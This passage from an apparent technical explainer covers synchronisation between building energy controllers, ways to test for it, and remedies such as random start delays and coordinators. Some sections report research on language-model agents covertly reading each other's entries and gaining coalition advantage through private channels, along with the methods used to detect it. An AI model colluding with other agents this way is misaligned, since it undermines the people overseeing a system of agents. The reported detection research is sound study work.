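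To test whether a battery and a charger controller are synchronising through the main meter, an engineer could subtract the battery's power from the meter reading before it reaches the charger controller. The controller would still receive a normal signal, but the battery could no longer affect that signal. If the synchronisation stopped, the meter reading must have been carrying it. Disconnecting the meter would be a cruder test, because the controller might switch to a backup mode.

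Small details of the set-up had large effects. The instructions told agents to check their workspace again before submitting an answer. Without that clause, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both laboratories. Every agent with a linked task looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but hardly any looked again. Similarly, a charger controller that reads the main meter only when a car arrives cannot react to a battery that starts an hour later.

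Abrahamsson and colleagues also tried to prevent the results from influencing the analysis. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. Before exchanging results, each side fixed its plans and data by sending the other hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. They did not follow the planned order exactly, because the first laboratory produced most of its data after its researcher had seen some early figures from the second. The follow-up with private stores followed the order, so its results are more reliable.

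Most of the pattern held in the second laboratory, but GPT-5.4 mini read another agent's entry in only 7 of 28 valid runs. With GPT-5.4, 49 of 50 runs failed because the service the researcher used to access the model often returned several commands at once. Anyone who tests controllers on suppliers' servers should therefore record the software version and count the failed runs.

Some apparent coordination was accidental. In a version with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 runs. In most of these reads, two agents had saved notes under the same name, such as "calc", and one of them retrieved the other's note instead of its own. When the researchers excluded reads of names that an agent had already used, only 2 of the 17 runs remained. Two building programs that write to the same setpoint could produce a similar false alarm.

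All four agents in each run were copies of one model, and the tasks suggested names for the saved results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents from different suppliers would behave. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite Hayler and co-authors (2026), who found that leading models coordinate much worse with other models than with copies of themselves.

An engineer could adapt the idea of linked tasks by having the battery charge each night in one of eight cheap hours, picked at random and not announced. A charger that needs one hour a night and runs independently of the battery has only about a 2% chance of avoiding the battery's hour on 30 nights in a row. A charger that did so would almost certainly be receiving information about the battery.

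### Comparing choices with the alternatives

Synchronisation can be harmless, so a test should also measure how much better the controllers could have done. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this shortfall for groups of language-model agents. The agents shared out software jobs, scheduled meetings or moved patients through hospitals, and a formula scored every possible combination of their choices. The overall regret is the best possible score minus the group's actual score.

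Each agent also has its own regret, which compares its reward with the best it could have obtained by changing only its own choice:

regret of agent i = max r_i(x′_i, x_others) − r_i(x_i, x_others)

Here r_i is the agent's reward, x_i is its actual choice, x′_i is an alternative, and x_others are the other agents' choices, which stay fixed. To look for collusion, the researchers subtract the average regret of agents inside a suspected group from the average regret of those outside it. A positive result, which they call coalition advantage, means the group's members came closer to their own best choices than the other agents did.

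The two kinds of regret can point in opposite directions. In the investing game described earlier, with g = 1.8, they are:

| Joint choice | Each player's own regret | Overall regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | $0.20 | $0 |
| Both keep their money | $0 | $3.20 |

When both learners keep investing, each passes up a small gain it could get by keeping its money. Spontaneous coupling would produce this pattern in the data, but so could poor training. When both keep their money, neither could do better by changing its choice alone, so the loss appears only in the overall regret. The same is true when the office overloads at 10 p.m., because the battery and the chargers each have zero regret on their own bills.

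Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without asking them to collude, then repeated each case from the same starting conditions without the channel. Coalition advantage was higher with the channel in 11 of the 19 models, and chance alone would produce a rise in about half. The average change was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the channel had no reliable effect on the agents' actions.

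The messages did change. Another language model rated them for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51. In a longer test of 50 runs, GPT-4.1 mini did gain an advantage from the private channel, but the researchers had chosen that model because its earlier result was high. The battery and the chargers don't send each other messages, so an engineer would have only their actions to examine.

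Applying this method to a building requires an agreed measure of a good result for the whole building and a way to calculate the results of alternative choices. Measuring coalition advantage also requires a suspected group to examine. Calculating the alternatives was simple in the researchers' tasks because each set of choices received a single score. In a building, heat and battery charge carry over from one hour to the next, so a different choice at 10 p.m. changes the options at midnight. An engineer would have to simulate the rest of the night for each alternative.

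### Access to suppliers' systems

How much an engineer can test depends on what the suppliers will provide.

| Method | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|
| Partial correlation and transfer entropy | Records of each machine's power on a common clock, with weather and prices |
| Freezing a controller | A manual override |
| Shifting its clock | Control of its time setting and price data |
| Replaying its actions | A way to send commands directly to the equipment |
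| Swapping controllers | Equipment that accepts another supplier's commands |
| Listing possible links | A complete list of inputs and outputs |
| Joint simulation | A working copy of the installed software |
| Measuring regret | The controllers' goals, a goal for the building and a model of it |

The owner can start without any supplier's help by fitting separate meters to the battery and charger circuits. Those meters should share a clock. If the clocks behind the two suppliers' own logs differ by even a few minutes, an effect could appear to come before its cause.

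Joint simulation requires the most cooperation. Suppliers may not want to reveal their designs, but a functional mock-up unit can contain compiled code, so a supplier could in principle provide a controller that others can run but not easily read. A controller on a supplier's server is harder to test because it normally runs in real time. Unless the supplier lets the engineer speed up its clock, simulating a month of operation would take a month.

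## Ways to prevent harmful synchronisation

A remedy helps only if it acts on the cause of the synchronisation. Insulating the wall between two rooms weakens the link between their thermostats but does nothing about a tariff that starts both heaters at 10 p.m. Random timing works better with many devices. It spreads out ten thousand air conditioners very well but often leaves two large machines running at the same time.

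### Random start delays

When a common driver synchronises devices, the simplest remedy is to make each one wait a random time before acting. Suppose 100 car chargers of 7 kW all start when the same cheap rate begins. Without a delay, they add 700 kW at once. If their starts are spread evenly over ten minutes, they add 70 kW a minute, so the equipment that regulates the grid has time to respond. But if every car charges for longer than ten minutes, the total still reaches 700 kW.

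Delays lower the peak only if they can be longer than the charging session. With starts spread evenly over such a window, the peak is roughly:

peak = combined power × (session length / window)

For two-hour sessions, halving the 700 kW peak would take a four-hour window.

Britain has required random delays in electric vehicle chargers since June 2022. Under the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and let a company adjust the maximum remotely. The owner can cancel the delay.

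The same regulations require most chargers to have default charging hours outside 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. If a manufacturer sets its chargers to start at 10 p.m. by default, they all share that start time. The rule on charging hours can therefore create the synchronisation that the random delay is meant to reduce.

In a consultation on its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the UK government said some companies had taken the right to cancel the delay to mean that owners could turn it off permanently. The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would let users cancel it for one event only. They would keep the limits of 10 and 30 minutes and, from the end of 2027, extend the delay to home batteries and many electric heating appliances.

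The government planned to put the draft before Parliament in the first half of 2026, but it is unclear whether Parliament has approved it. In August 2026, the UK Government's legislation website still had only the original 2021 text, although that alone does not show that the old rule was still in force.

A ten-minute delay matters little to a driver whose car charges overnight, but it can cause problems for heating. In its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter*, the trade association BEAMA reports strong support among heating manufacturers for an exemption. They expect their appliances to be on nearly all the time, so the delay could keep interrupting the heating and make homes less comfortable. A heating controller that acts late may also overshoot, as in the earlier example with a slow sensor.

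### Different cheap hours and shares of capacity

Giving devices different cheap hours lowers the peak and slows the rise. If the 100 chargers form four groups whose cheap periods start two hours apart, and each car charges for two hours at the start of its period, the peak is 175 kW instead of 700 kW.

Rowland, in *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, recommends staggered tariffs. She compared smart-meter data from 854 British homes during a week in November 2024. In the 408 homes with an electric car, demand rose sharply at 00:30, when one supplier's cheap rate began, and dropped at 05:30, when it ended. However, staggered tariffs are more complex and may give some customers less convenient hours. They also don't stop a battery and a car charger in the same home from starting together if both follow that home's cheap period.

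Samende and colleagues propose a different remedy after finding new night-time peaks in their charging trial. The local network operator would give each company that controls chargers an allocated capacity, based on its past demand and the current state of the network. The scheme divides the company's demand into bands:

| Share of allocated capacity | Band |
|---|---|
| 0–40% | Low |
| 40–70% | Ideal |
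| 70–100% | High |
| Above 100% | Critical overload |

The company would earn a fixed fee for each kilowatt-hour it used while below its allocation. If it exceeded the allocation, the operator could withhold part of the payment, or waive this penalty if the network was not congested. The company would also receive a payment that rose as it spread its demand more evenly.

In the imaginary office, the battery and chargers might receive the 170 kW that is spare at 10 p.m. Running together at full power, they would draw 232 kW, or 136% of that allocation. The payments would discourage this but not prevent it. The reward for improvement could also favour companies whose charging was badly bunched to begin with.

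The scheme does not appear to have been tested live. Samende and colleagues say in their abstract that they demonstrate a real-life implementation, but they report no results from one and leave real-time operation to future work.

### A common change of setpoint

Grid companies can reduce demand by slightly raising the setpoints of many air conditioners, but raising them all at once can synchronise the units. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, simulated 10,000 identical units with a setpoint of 20 °C, a 1 °C deadband and an outdoor temperature of 28 °C. Each unit used 5.6 kW when running. The units started at random temperatures within the deadband, so the total load was fairly smooth. After ten simulated hours, every setpoint rose by 0.5 °C.

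Assuming the units had been evenly spread through their cycles, their values imply roughly this sequence:

| Time after the change | What happens | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Running units in rooms below 20 °C switch off | Drops from 16 to 8 MW |
| 15 minutes | The last running units cool their rooms to 20 °C and switch off | 0 MW |
| 41 minutes | The warmest rooms reach 21 °C and their units switch on | Starts to rise |
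| 1 hour 50 minutes | More than half the units are running | About 30 MW |

The peak is twice the new average of about 15 MW. The change synchronises the units because it turns them all off, much as a long expensive period synchronises batteries by emptying them. When Bendtsen and Sridharan varied the units' heat capacity by about 10%, the oscillations died out slowly. More variation made them die out faster.

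### Restoring the spread

In Bendtsen and Sridharan's remedy, each unit narrows its deadband by a random amount when the new setpoint arrives. With these settings, a unit whose deadband halves completes a cycle in about 55 minutes instead of 109, so units with different deadbands soon stop switching at the same time. The deadbands then gradually return to their full width, because a very narrow one would make a unit switch on and off too often.

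The other part spaces the units evenly. Each unit switches at a chosen moment in every cycle, even if its temperature has not reached a limit. It notes when the units just before and just after it switched, then moves its own time to the midpoint. Four units with a 60-minute cycle would adjust like this:

| Cycle | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
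| 1 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.25 | 20 | 36.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 21.25 | 40 |
| Eventually | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The units do not communicate, but each must detect changes in the total load. Bendtsen and Sridharan proved that identical units eventually become evenly spaced, but this can be very slow when there are many units. With N units, each cycle multiplies the broadest unevenness in their spacing by cos(π/N). Halving it takes two cycles with four units and about 56 with 20. With 10,000 units and a cycle of 109 minutes, halving it would take nearly 3,000 years. The units would also switch less than a second apart, which would make individual changes hard to detect.

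The random deadbands must therefore account for nearly all the damping in the simulation of 10,000 units. They suppressed most of the oscillation after about one cycle, but a large peak remained just after the setpoint change. Bendtsen and Sridharan suggest that a planned sequence of setpoint changes would probably work better than one abrupt step. The midpoint rule seems more useful for a few chillers in one building.

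Luchnikov, Métivier and colleagues (2020), in *Super-relaxation of space-time-quantized ensemble of energy loads to curtail their synchronization*, propose using the total load to restore the spread faster. In their model, an air conditioner that reaches a temperature limit switches after a random delay. A central operator measures the total load and broadcasts how quickly the units should switch:

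rate of switching off = r(2n)^α

rate of switching on = r(2(1 − n))^α

Here n is the share of units running, r is the normal rate and α sets the strength of the response. In this model, half the units normally run. If 75% are running and α is 2, units waiting to switch off do so at 2.25 times the normal rate, while those waiting to switch on do so at a quarter of the normal rate.

The total load can then settle much faster than the individual temperatures, but rooms become less comfortable. If the normal delay averages ten minutes and the temperature changes by 2 °C an hour, a room passes its limit by 0.3 °C on average. At a quarter of the normal rate, it would pass the limit by 1.3 °C. Luchnikov and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the model divides time into steps. Their model uses identical units, so real equipment might behave differently.

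### Zones that pull each other together

When heat or shared equipment keeps pulling the controllers back into step, they need a lasting difference, because the effect of a single random shuffle wears off. For example, suppose two identical zones have 48-minute cycles and the strong link of 0.5 kW per degree used earlier. Widening one zone's deadband from 1 to 1.1 °C lengthens its cycle to about 53 minutes. By the earlier formula, the link can keep the zones locked only if that cycle is no longer than about 50.5 minutes, so they no longer lock.

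This costs almost nothing, but the heaters will still sometimes run together as their cycles shift relative to each other. If the supply cannot carry both, the building needs a control that stops them from running at the same time.

Ongoing randomness can also disrupt synchronisation, as it did in the supermarket model. Keeping the supply temperature constant works better for zones that share an air handler.

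### When synchronisation is wanted

A grid company sometimes wants many devices to act together, for example when a power station fails. A random delay of up to ten minutes would postpone the average response by five minutes. Britain's rules therefore don't apply the delay when a charger is providing this kind of service.

Bendtsen and Sridharan's setpoint change was a planned reduction too. It lowered average consumption by about 2 MW in a varied population of 10,000 units. Their values imply that only about 1 MW of this was lasting. The rest was probably a temporary saving while the rooms warmed by half a degree. Consumption dropped much further at first, but it later peaked, which could cause trouble if the grid was still short of power. A planned reduction therefore needs to synchronise the units at the start and desynchronise them afterwards.

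### Remedies for learning controllers

A designer can penalise learning controllers for joint peaks, train them differently or add an explicit coordinator. The penalty used by Sun and colleagues worked well in simulation but required data about every household. Within a single building, the main meter could measure the combined load, so the suppliers would not need to share detailed data.

A penalty works only if the controller incurs it while learning. If the charger supplier trains its policy on a load record that predates the battery, the chargers never create a new peak in training, so the penalty never applies. The policy would still start charging at 10 p.m. after the owner installed the battery. The supplier would have to include the battery in training or let the policy keep learning on site.

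Varied training requires the least cooperation, but its effect is uncertain. It may lead controllers to choose different hours when several cost the same, but probably not when one is clearly cheapest. The fixed random differences that Kasnesis and colleagues gave their agents helped only half the time.

A coordinator controls the combined load directly. The table compares some remedies in the imaginary office. It assumes that the background load stays at 80 kW, the battery needs two hours at 100 kW, the twelve cars need 264 kWh and the cheap rate lasts from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

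| Arrangement | Highest load overnight | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both start at 10 p.m. | 312 kW | Midnight |
| Both have a random delay of up to ten minutes | 312 kW | 12:10 a.m. |
| Each picks a random hour to start | 312 kW on 39% of nights, otherwise 212 kW | 6 a.m. |
| Chargers wait for the battery to finish | 212 kW | 2 a.m. |
| A coordinator slows the chargers to keep the total at 250 kW | 250 kW | About 1 a.m. |

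With only two large machines, random timing makes them run at the same time too often to protect a 250 kW supply. A fixed charging order or a power limit solves the problem without raising the energy bill, because all the charging still happens at the cheap rate. Neither method requires access to a neural network's internals, but the chargers must accept a command to wait or slow down.

Coordinating larger groups takes more calculation. Jeddi, Mishra and Ledwich (2020), in *Distributed Load Scheduling in Residential Neighborhoods for Coordinated Operation*, designed a coordinator for home energy systems. It looks for schedules that jointly minimise households' bills and the operator's cost when demand differs from the power it has already bought. The schedules must also keep the current in every cable within its limit.

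Jeddi and colleagues split the scheduling problem into smaller ones, because solving it all on a central computer would require heavy calculation and detailed information from every household. Each home plans the use of its own appliances and battery and sends only its total consumption for each hour. The operator adjusts the prices to encourage schedules that suit the network.

In simulation, this kept the network within its normal limits while benefiting the households and the operator. However, the model assumes that every household has agreed to take part and that the forecasts of consumption, prices and solar power are correct. If a car came home late, the system would have to plan again.

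### Markets that synchronise their members

Coordination through prices can also cause synchronisation. In transactive control, devices bid for electricity in a local market, which sets a price that keeps their combined demand within a limit. Bids usually rise with need, so a heater in a cold room bids more than one in a warm room.

Suppose the hundred 10 kW zones from the earlier example normally draw about 510 kW, with temperatures spread between 20 and 21 °C. For two hours, a market limits them to 400 kW. Every five minutes, the 40 coldest zones win power and warm up while the other 60 cool down. This shares the heat fairly, but it also brings the temperatures together. After two hours, all the zones are within a few tenths of a degree of 19.5 °C.

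When the limit ends, every zone is below 20 °C, so every thermostat turns its heater on. The load jumps to 1,000 kW for about 35 minutes, then falls to almost zero as the zones reach 21 °C within minutes of each other. If the limit returns every afternoon, it can synchronise the heaters again each day.

Raising the limit gradually avoids the jump. At 600 kW, the zones would take about two hours to return to an average of 20.5 °C. The market also needs current information, because with prices a day out of date, the batteries in the earlier example moved back and forth between two cheap hours.

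### If the coordinator fails

A coordinator adds a single point of failure. If it stops working, every device that depends on it may lose its instructions at the same time. A faulty command could be worse, because it might start all the devices at once.

The risk grows as one company controls more appliances. Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation* describes British plans to license companies that create, change or time the signals that control these appliances. The draft appliance rules would let such companies adjust the random delay remotely, so one company could shorten it on many appliances at once. The UK Government plans to set licence conditions that stop companies from using this power in ways that endanger the grid.

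The government also proposes guidance for outages. An appliance that loses its connection would continue as before. After a power cut, it would cancel earlier instructions from a control company, wait for new ones and apply a random delay to any load that resumes. The delay would not apply if someone switched the appliance on by hand. The guidance would be voluntary at first, and the government intends to make it law from 2029.

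Random delays would slow the surge in the office after a power cut, but they would not keep the battery and chargers below the supply limit. Each needs a safe limit that applies when it loses contact with the coordinator, such as the separate limits of 70 and 100 kW suggested earlier for testing. If both instead charge at full power from 10 p.m. when they lose contact, the 312 kW peak will return.
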